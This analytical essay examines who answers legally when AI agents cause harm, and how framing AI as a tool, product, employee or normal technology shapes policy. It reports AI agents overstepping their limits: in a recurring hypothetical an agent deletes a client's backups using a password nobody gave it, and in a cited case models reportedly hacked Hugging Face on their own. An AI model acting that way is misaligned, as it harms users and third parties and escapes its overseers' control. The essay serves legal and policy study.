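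The argument would probably have failed for a human call-centre worker too, since employers ordinarily answer for what their staff tell customers at work. The tribunal therefore didn't need to decide whether a chatbot is a tool or an agent. It seems to have heard no evidence about how the airline's chatbot worked or who had built it, and treated it as part of the airline's website. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it offers little guidance on a harm like the deleted backups, because the risk of a chatbot giving wrong information about fares is easy to foresee.

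### California rules out one excuse

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill that has since become law, cites the Air Canada case as an example of a defendant blaming the machine. The committee explains that the bill is meant to keep people responsible for the harm they cause, however sophisticated or autonomous their tools are. It knew of no defendant who had won by arguing otherwise.

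Under the enacted text, in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that it did so autonomously. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had feared that this would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. The final text expressly allows evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and whether others were at fault.

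So none of the three companies could argue in a Californian court that the agent deleted the backups by itself. But each could still say that the deletion was unforeseeable, or that one of the other two should have prevented it. One supporter of the bill pointed out that it doesn't make a victim's case any easier to prove.

A victim can lose in court even when everyone knows that agents sometimes go wrong. If the seller's agents do 10,000 jobs a year and one job in 20,000 causes $400,000 of damage, the average damage is $200,000 a year. A $150,000 safeguard would halve that, saving $100,000. Courts often judge care by weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, and by that test the seller was not careless to go without the safeguard. The victims would bear the whole $200,000. Under strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was careful, the seller would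 bear it instead. The seller still wouldn't buy this safeguard, but it would have good reason to look for a cheaper one.

### Laws that say AI is not a person

Several American states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, the status that lets someone own property, make contracts and be a defendant. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with an act that excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the definition of "person" in its code (FastDemocracy's *HB 849*). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copy Utah's definitions and share a list of 11 things that can't be persons, including AI, the weather and astronomical objects.

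The Regulatory Review objects that these measures have no expiry date and no procedure for considering new science about whether AI could be conscious. That is a fair complaint about bills that declare AI incapable of consciousness, as Ohio's does. But legal personhood has never depended on consciousness. Companies are legal persons and can be sued, even though they have no feelings.

Denying AI systems personhood means that a victim can't sue the AI, but it doesn't settle which human or company should pay. Ohio's House Bill 469 would deny AI systems personhood and also specify who is liable. According to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), the user or owner of an AI system would be responsible for any harm it causes, whether they used it as intended or misused it. A developer or manufacturer would be liable only if a defect in the design, construction or instructions caused the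 harm. A developer couldn't reduce its liability just by labelling the system "aligned". A bill before the Missouri House divides responsibility in much the same way.

The Ohio bill's sponsor, Representative Claggett, told News From The States that courts should hold responsible the human who did wrong, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". He also said that the state wouldn't blame companies whose software is correct. With an ordinary program, a customer can often tell whether the software worked. It is much less clear what "correct" would mean for the agent that deleted the backups, since it followed its instructions and did reduce the storage bill. Unless the client could prove a defect in a model it had never seen, the accountancy firm would pay.

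### AI as a product

Product liability law places responsibility first on the manufacturer. Europe has had such rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new directive into national law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product, and any company that develops an agent or sells one under its own brand as a manufacturer. If a defect injures someone, harms them psychologically or destroys their personal data, the manufacturer must pay even if it took every care, and it can't exclude this liability in its terms and conditions.

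The directive leaves out purely financial losses and data that people use for work. A family could claim if a defect made an agent delete their photographs, but the accountancy firm's client could not, because its backups are business data. A customer whose agent sent their savings to the wrong account could not claim either, because that loss is purely financial. JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details would have to bear such losses themselves. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that the bank is also blocking outside agents from customers' accounts.

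The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would go further. It treats AI systems as products and covers financial losses. Developers would be strictly liable for a defective condition that made a system unreasonably dangerous. The bill also defines a product's design to include its "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could hardly argue that the agent's use of an old password was unrelated to its design. A business that uses the system would be liable in the developer's place if it substantially modified or deliberately misused it, or if the developer couldn't pay or was beyond the court's reach.

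One part of the bill brings back foreseeability, since someone who claims that a design was defective would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. But courts could infer a defect without proof of exactly what went wrong if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. That would help a client who can't inspect the model. The bill seems unlikely to pass, since wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* records no action on it after it was referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced.

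A product is normally something a company has sold or distributed, but AI agents can do damage before they are sold or distributed. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate about who should answer for harm during testing. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, and one of them, Kim van Sparrentak, wanted it to cover testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

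### AI as an employee

Under employment law, an employer generally pays for the wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, even if it chose, trained and supervised them carefully. Courts could also apply this rule to AI agents by asking whether the deletion would have been wrongful had an employee done it. It clearly would, so the accountancy firm would have to pay, even if no one proved that a manager had been careless.

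This would close the gap that negligence leaves, but the analogy is imperfect. The rule normally applies only if the employee has committed a wrong, and a machine that isn't a person may be unable to commit one. Employers can also escape liability when an employee does something entirely unconnected with the job. A firm might argue that breaking into a client's server was unconnected with the job of saving on storage.

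A current lawsuit uses the language of this model. In July 2026, OpenAI's models, acting on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Moon (2026), *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own*). In September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz (2026), *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The suit asks the court to stop the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

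The claim seems closer to ordinary negligence than to an employer's responsibility for its staff, which is what the slogan suggests. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the allegation that OpenAI failed to rein in hundreds of agents that it knew were out of control. The case is in a California court, where section 1714.46 should prevent OpenAI from defending itself by saying that the agents acted autonomously. If the group can prove that OpenAI knew the agents were out of control, the company will also struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the break-in.

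Some legal scholars think that AI agents will need their own place in the law. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, predicts that they will take on three legal roles, and gives the example of a founder who runs a start-up with agents instead of staff. Without the founder's oversight, one agent collects material from websites, perhaps in breach of their terms, and another writes forecasts that may mislead investors. Because these acts would be legal wrongs if a person did them, Kolt argues that agents become subjects of law in practice, whatever their formal legal status. Kolt also predicts that agents will use the law, for instance by signing a contract to buy data and suing if the seller doesn't deliver, and that they will help make and enforce it, since they can already draft legislation and interpret contracts.

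Kolt forecasts these roles without proposing to make AI a legal person. The roles support the recommendation that developers design agents to follow the law as well as their users' instructions. An agent built that way might have left the client's server alone. But treating an agent as a subject of law doesn't compensate anyone, because the agent has no money. If the law let agents own property and pay their own debts, a company could do its riskiest work through an agent with almost nothing in its account. Ohio's bill addresses a similar tactic by human owners, and would let victims sue a parent company that deliberately underfunded its AI subsidiary.

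The models give different answers to the case of the backups:

| Rule | How it treats AI | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|
| California's section 1714.46 | As an instrument, however autonomous | Anyone the client can prove was at fault, and otherwise nobody |
| Ohio's House Bill 469 (not law) | As an instrument that can't be a person | The accountancy firm, unless the client proves a defect |
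| AI LEAD Act (not law) | As a product | The developer, if the agent was defective |
| EU product liability directive | As a product | Nobody under this directive, because the data belonged to a business |
| Employer's liability, if courts extended it | As an employee | The accountancy firm |

### Whether the wording changes whom people blame

Judges and jurors might assign blame differently depending on how a lawyer describes an AI system. Ziv Epstein and colleagues ran an early experiment on wording in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), prompted by an AI-generated portrait that had sold for $432,000 at Christie's. They found that people's views on who deserves credit for such a work varied with how humanlike they considered AI. They then described the AI to some participants as a tool and to others as an agent. Participants given the agent description assigned less responsibility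 to the artist who used the system, and more to the technologist behind it, than those given the tool description.

This complicates the fear that agent language lets companies escape responsibility. In the experiment, agent language shifted responsibility from the user towards the maker, and also affected how people saw the machine. But people want credit for a picture, and participants may reason differently about a loss that somebody has to pay for.

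*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) examined harm, but varied what the AI did rather than what it was called. Participants judged a human and an AI system, one of which gave an instruction while the other carried out a hack. In one version, the AI told the human to make money, and the human independently decided to hack banks. When the instruction left the method open, participants put more of the blame on the hacker and thought the hacker was better placed to foresee the harm, regardless of whether the hacker was the human or the AI.

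People therefore seem willing to blame an AI that chooses a harmful method. California's law keeps that argument out of court, but it might still influence jurors when they decide how careless the human defendants were. A more direct test would be to give mock jurors the story of the backups, in two versions that differ only in calling the AI a "tool" or an "agent", and ask them to divide the damages between the accountancy firm, the seller and the developer.

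### Two ways to pass the blame

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that agent language misleads investigators. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries into the Hugging Face break-in. Nguyen and colleagues think that if investigators concentrate on how the models behaved, and not on the environment they ran in and the decisions managers made, they risk helping OpenAI defend itself.

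The warning is useful to investigators, who have to decide which documents to demand and whom to question. But as a legal defense, blaming the machine failed for Air Canada and is now banned in California. The word "rogue" can even hurt a company, because a company that knew its agents were going rogue and kept them running looks worse than one whose program was faulty. Avoiding all talk of what agents do would also make it harder to establish what the managers should have foreseen.

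Calling AI a tool carries the opposite risk, that makers will pass the blame to users. People usually blame the carpenter for an accident with a hammer, because a hammer does only what the carpenter makes it do. An AI agent also does things that its developer's training made likely and that its user can't predict. The Ohio and Missouri bills nevertheless hold the user or owner responsible first, and require proof of a defect before the developer pays. JPMorgan's warning also leaves the customer with the loss. Of the two risks, this one seems more likely to change who pays in the next few years, because legislators are already drafting bills that put responsibility on users, while hardly anyone is proposing to hold the machine responsible.

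Treating AI as a product corrects some of this while still regarding it as a tool. Manufacturers have always shared responsibility for tools, and an agent's developer controls more of what its product does than a hammer's maker does. Users still control a good deal, including which files and accounts an agent can reach, and the accountancy firm could have deleted the old password. But only the seller and the developer could have tested, across thousands of runs, whether the agent uses passwords that nobody gave it. They have little reason to run such tests under a rule that makes the firm bear the whole loss.

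## Resilience or restriction: the policies each framing supports

In Part IV of their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor make resilience their main strategy for governing AI. They borrow a scheme from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who list four ways to govern a new technology: analysing risks in advance, taking precautions against harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, imposing liability, and building resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor think that risk analysis and precaution suit AI badly, because its risks are hard to identify before people use it. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but courts apply it only after harm has occurred. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer it to risk analysis and precaution, but worry that causes are often uncertain and that the threat of lawsuits discourages useful work.

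### Why splitting the difference may fail

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise between the two sides of the superintelligence debate would work, because defending against the danger one side fears can increase the danger the other fears. Suppose a government lets only three licensed companies train powerful models. Inspectors could watch three companies closely, which would help if the main danger were a system escaping its makers' control. But if AI is a normal technology, the main danger is people using it to gain money and power at others' expense, and the government would have made everyone dependent on three firms. A flaw in one firm's model would also affect every product built on it, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread easily because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

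This is their main reason for opposing drastic measures. They also argue that a liberal state cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that people with different values can accept, and that do little damage if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

The argument about legitimacy is weaker than it seems, because many safety rules rest on forecasts that some reasonable people dispute, and a decision not to regulate also exposes people to risks they may reasonably reject. The argument about concentrated power is stronger, but it has to be weighed against how easily each mistake could be undone. Breaking up a monopoly may take years, but a government can do it, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the numbers that make it work, once thousands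 of people have copied it.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor would do

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a major goal. Researchers know little about how criminals and hostile states use AI. The AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it mostly contains cases that journalists found interesting. Narayanan and Kapoor would fund research on these gaps, require more monitoring of how people use AI and how it fails, and have officials explain what evidence would help them decide. They would also judge every AI policy partly by the evidence it produces. By this test, openness isn't always better, because although outsiders can study an open-weight model more easily, a company that runs a model on its own servers can see more of what its users do.

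People who see AI as a normal technology mostly want regulators to deal with how AI is used rather than how it is developed, with transparency rules as an exception. Many risky sectors already have regulators whose rules apply whether or not a product contains AI. When new dangers appear, governments can add rules, as they did after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading seems to have played a part. Markets then adopted new circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply.

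But regulating by sector can be too crude. An insurer might use AI to reject claims or merely to read scanned forms, so a law that labels all insurance "high-risk" would burden a harmless task. A law that recognises only "automated" and "human" decisions is also too crude, because it gives companies no credit for forms of oversight between the two. Well-designed rules can even speed adoption. After American regulators clarified the rules for small drones in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly.

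Their resilience policies include protecting a free press and fair labour markets, and hiring more technical experts in government. They also want early warning systems, accident reporting, and incentives for software makers to use AI to find flaws in their own products. They expect all of these to help however AI develops. They are more cautious about promoting competition, open-weight models and a diversity of regulators, since these could make a superintelligence harder to control.

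### The case against nonproliferation

Nonproliferation policies include export controls on chips, licences for building powerful models and bans on open-weight ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think these policies can't work for long, because many organisations know how to build capable models and the cost keeps falling. If the computing power needed to train a certain model halved every year, a job that takes 10,000 chips now would take about 310 in five years. Inspectors who could find a data centre with 10,000 chips might easily miss one with 310.

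They also call nonproliferation brittle. If a country's safety depends on keeping a capability secret, one theft or one cheaper training method can defeat the policy. Officials may also have neglected the defences they would then need.

Their most original argument is that restriction can give AI systems more power. A developer that distrusts its users might let a chatbot read their search history to judge whether a request is malicious. The chatbot then has more personal data and more authority, although the aim was to make it safer. This is a good objection to some measures, but not to others, such as limits on chip exports, which don't give any model access to anyone's data.

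Resilience also has a limit, because people can recover only from a shock they survive. A city can rebuild after a fire and write a better building code, but in the worse ending of *AI 2027*, nobody would be left to learn from what happened. Anyone who takes that ending seriously has a reason to accept burdensome and imperfect restrictions if they provide more time. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer depends on their view that layered controls can stop a misaligned system before it gains that much power.

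### Thompson accepts half of the argument

Derek Thompson's worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons prompted Kapoor and Narayanan's reply of May 2026, but he praised their original essay as one of the wisest pieces he had read about AI. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) found that the essay fitted the American economy well, with average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising pay and employment even for radiologists. He also pointed out that a "normal" technology can go through a dangerous period before regulation catches up, as meatpacking and coal mining did, and asked what would follow if the essay were wrong.

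According to the reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Thompson thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it gains dangerous abilities that even its developers did not foresee. He suggests this compels governments to adopt "extraordinary" rules, including bans on selling products that are too dangerous.

Kapoor and Narayanan list three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It restricts people because of harms that are only anticipated. It burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as the makers of a tool that criminals might misuse. And it bypasses the normal process of government, for instance by emergency declaration. An emergency order against a chatbot that someone might misuse has all three marks, while a law against hacking has none. The more marks a measure has, the stronger they think its justification should be.

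Kapoor and Narayanan use encryption as a warning about restricting technology. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it always have a way to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later officials undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the public has sometimes accepted greater state power, as when terrorist attacks with dynamite led to more surveillance by the FBI.

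Cybersecurity is their example of resilience. When the first computer worms spread, teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites. The lasting response was to improve browsers and operating systems, patch them faster and pay people who reported flaws, rather than restrict access to computers. Software makers also gained from "fuzzers", programs that feed unusual inputs into software to see what breaks. Anyone can download a fuzzer, and fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match.

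Encryption is a convenient example for Kapoor and Narayanan's side because it mainly protects the people who use it. The history of cybersecurity is a fairer comparison, though they concede that the transition was painful and that government action might have reduced the damage.

Thompson's point about unforeseen abilities supports testing more directly than it supports bans. A legislature can't list an ability nobody has discovered, but it can require developers to look for dangerous abilities before release. Thompson could fairly reply that a test achieves little if nobody has the authority to stop a release after an alarming result. The dispute is then about who should have that authority and how much evidence they should need.

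### Slow adoption doesn't slow attackers

The concession that attackers can skip the slow steps of adoption is important because slow diffusion is the best-known part of Kapoor and Narayanan's view, and readers may assume it offers general protection.

Slow diffusion protects people from some accidents. If a hospital hasn't given an AI agent control of its drug orders, the agent can't make a mistake with them. Slow diffusion also gives workers and regulators time to adjust. But it can leave people more vulnerable to deliberate attacks, because most defenders are organisations, which are slow to adopt new tools. Suppose a criminal gang starts using a new model in the week of its release, while a hospital needs nine months to buy a defensive product, test it and repair its systems. The hospital is exposed for almost the whole nine months. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slow institutions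 are, those institutions need help with their defences all the more urgently.

Attackers face delays too, but for other reasons. Someone who gets advice on biological weapons from a chatbot still has to obtain materials and equipment and learn skills that are hard to put into writing. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to make those steps harder, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Thompson's worry is harder to answer for computer attacks, which have fewer physical steps.

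### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

A real case arose a month before their exchange. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model had found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

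Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that the model's hacking abilities came from general improvements, not special training. This supports Thompson's point about unforeseen dangers. It also supports Kapoor and Narayanan's doubts about restriction, since every leading company was pursuing the same general improvements.

A strict policy of nonproliferation would have kept the model within a small, vetted group and stopped other developers from releasing anything comparable. A policy of resilience would have given it to as many defenders as possible, including hospitals and schools, and paid for repairs. Anthropic did some of both. It withheld the model from the public but gave it to large companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, to the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical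 software. It also promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to organisations that help protect open-source software.

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where the model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of them. They confirmed that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them.

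Repairs had become the bottleneck. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. Many of the reports were recent, so that share was bound to rise, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Businesses that used another Claude model on their own code had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Those businesses had paid staff and direct control of the code, while many open-source projects depend on volunteers.

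Anthropic's spending looks poorly matched to this problem. The credits were worth up to 25 times as much as the donations, although maintainers needed time more than they needed reports of flaws. The comparison is rough, because people can also use a model to write patches.

Withholding a model helps mainly by giving defenders time. If defenders knew of 1,000 serious flaws and could repair 100 a month, 400 would still be open when attackers got an equally capable model six months later. If defenders repaired flaws twice as fast, they would finish in five months. Restriction and resilience therefore work well together for a short period, but only the faster repairs continue to help after the restriction ends.

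That period may be short. In October, Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models trailed the leaders by about half a year. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient, and accept that restricting access might help in the short run. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) expect that many older systems won't get patches fast enough, and say there may be a few years of constant hacking before continuous patching becomes normal.

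The case also exposes a weakness in the comparison with fuzzers. A fuzzer can show that a program crashes, but turning that crash into an attack usually takes skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them. Exploits help defenders show which flaws matter most, but attackers can use them immediately, while defenders still have to write a patch and get people to install it.

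Glasswing also left a private company to decide who could protect themselves first. Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, argue that a company's internal judgment, however well-intentioned, should not be the only control on such a technology. Their objection applies equally to a company's decision to release the model to everyone. On 6 October, Anthropic widened access by letting security professionals apply for one of three levels, but it still set the terms.

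### From a voluntary framework to a forced withdrawal

The American government soon took a larger part in such decisions. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. When such an order was still a rumour, Kapoor and Narayanan had placed it fairly low on their scale of extraordinary measures, because early access could give defenders time to prepare. But 30 days is not much time, since serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, according to Anthropic's May update, and users then had to install the patches.

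On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes these events and concludes that companies now face a licensing system in practice.

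The forced withdrawal has at least two of Kapoor and Narayanan's three marks. It applied to the maker of the models, not to anyone who had misused them, and the department used its own powers, without a new law. Whether it was also precautionary depends on what evidence of harm the department had. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

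Events therefore support Kapoor and Narayanan's warning in May that such controls tend to grow. But someone who favours restriction could instead conclude that Congress should pass a licensing law with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. Such a law would avoid Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint about bypassing normal government, though it would still burden companies because of what others might do.

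### What three states require

State legislatures have mostly chosen to require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report incidents within 15 days and to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they assess and limit serious risks. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It will require them to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

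These laws put duties on model developers, who Narayanan and Kapoor usually think are the wrong target for regulation. But they make an exception for transparency because it produces evidence, and all three laws fit that exception. The laws are also much less restrictive than the withdrawal in June because developers can still release their models. The penalties are modest: New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the threshold. Publicity and the risk of lawsuits may matter more to such a company.

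Disclosure by a developer doesn't make a hospital with old software any safer unless someone uses the published framework to fix the hospital's systems. Kapoor and Narayanan think that governments neglect this part of resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the American federal government often does badly, and because it is easier to justify putting burdens on AI companies. This explanation is candid, but it weakens their proposal. If a government is too slow to organise resilience, knowing that resilience would work better is little help when a dangerous model is due next month.

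### Who gains, who loses and who can bargain

The cultural and social technology framing leads to different priorities. Farrell and Shalizi want social scientists and computer scientists to study who benefits from AI, who is hurt, and which information disappears when an institution relies on a model's summaries. They also call for political coordination like the coordination that helped people cope with earlier stages of industrialisation.

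Farrell and colleagues are particularly concerned about the people who write the text on which companies train models. A single writer has almost no bargaining power. If a model learns from 10 million articles, a journalist who withdraws 500 of them removes 0.005%, which the developer will hardly notice. The loss would be much greater if all journalists withdrew their articles, so writers need some way to act together, such as a union, a licensing body or a law.

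Narayanan and Kapoor are more specific. They say publishers' inability to bargain collectively has made many of their deals with AI companies exploitative, and suggest mandatory negotiations overseen by a regulator. They also want governments to consider taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts. They reach these proposals by comparing AI with electricity, but the proposals address the problem that Farrell and colleagues describe.

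Besides pay for creators, Farrell and colleagues want AI to have its own equivalents of libel law and deposit insurance. These could work like a carbon tax. The price of coal leaves out the damage from its carbon emissions, and a government can use the tax to add some of that information. Similarly, an agency that uses a model to summarise public comments could have staff read a random sample in full, so that they have some chance of noticing what the model leaves out.

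Such institutions depend on people being able to say what has gone wrong. Farrell and Shalizi fear that citizens will struggle to do this, just as the farmers who sold grain in Chicago struggled. Their approach is less useful for urgent threats, such as a model that can break into computers. But it raises the question of why some of the world's richest companies were among the first to get protection, which a purely technical account of Glasswing would miss.

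### Can people refuse a normal technology?

Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, objects to the word "normal". In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk given on 23 November, Watters (2026) argues that the word places AI in a familiar story of constant technological progress. Promises of abundance and predictions of doom both imply that people have no choice, and Watters insists that they do. Watters also draws on the historian David Noble, who showed how corporate and military interests shaped factory automation in post-war America. On that account, a technology's path reflects the power of those who pay for it and is not simply the next step in progress.

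If Watters is right about the word, it makes refusing AI harder to defend. A school that would look prudent for turning down an experimental product looks backward when AI is seen as the new electricity, even if its reasons are the same.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that technology determines its own future. They note that public opposition severely limited the use of nuclear power in many countries, which shows that people can refuse a normal technology. They also warn governments against adopting AI too quickly, citing a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law. Still, Part IV of their essay gives much more attention to removing obstacles to adoption than to deciding when to do without AI. They could meet much of Watters's criticism by adding a right to refuse, for example by letting people who apply for benefits deal with a human official instead of a chatbot.

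### What both camps accept

In their joint statement in Asterisk, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the *AI 2027* team agreed on many policies. They want frontier developers to disclose their safety measures and publish detailed reports on why they consider their systems safe. They want independent auditors to examine systems during training as well as at the end of it. They also support stronger protection for whistleblowers and "safe harbours", which protect independent researchers from legal or other retaliation when they test a company's system in good faith.

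Both camps also want government officials with enough expertise to follow the industry, and neither would let current AI systems control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions on their own. Both think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders learn to use it.

Other measures divide the framings:

| Measure | Where it fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
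| Safety frameworks, incident reports and audits | Normal technology and *AI 2027* | They produce evidence whichever view is right |
| Paying for repairs and giving defenders access | Mainly normal technology | Repairs help whoever the attacker is |
| Brief government access before release | *AI 2027*, and normal technology if it stays limited | It gives defenders time, but can grow into licensing |
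| Licences and forced withdrawals | Mainly *AI 2027* | A few developers are easier to watch |
| Caps on computing power | Aguirre's version of the tool framing | They aim to prevent systems that are autonomous, general and highly intelligent |
| Collective bargaining for creators | Cultural technology and normal technology | It affects who gains from AI |

The joint statement also covers recursive self-improvement, on which the two camps otherwise disagree most. Both agree that a rapid, secret increase in AI capabilities would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one. They want information about new capabilities, safety incidents and methods of control to reach the public quickly. This commits Narayanan and Kapoor to some scrutiny of what happens inside laboratories before a product's release, even though they expect most of AI's effects to come from its use.
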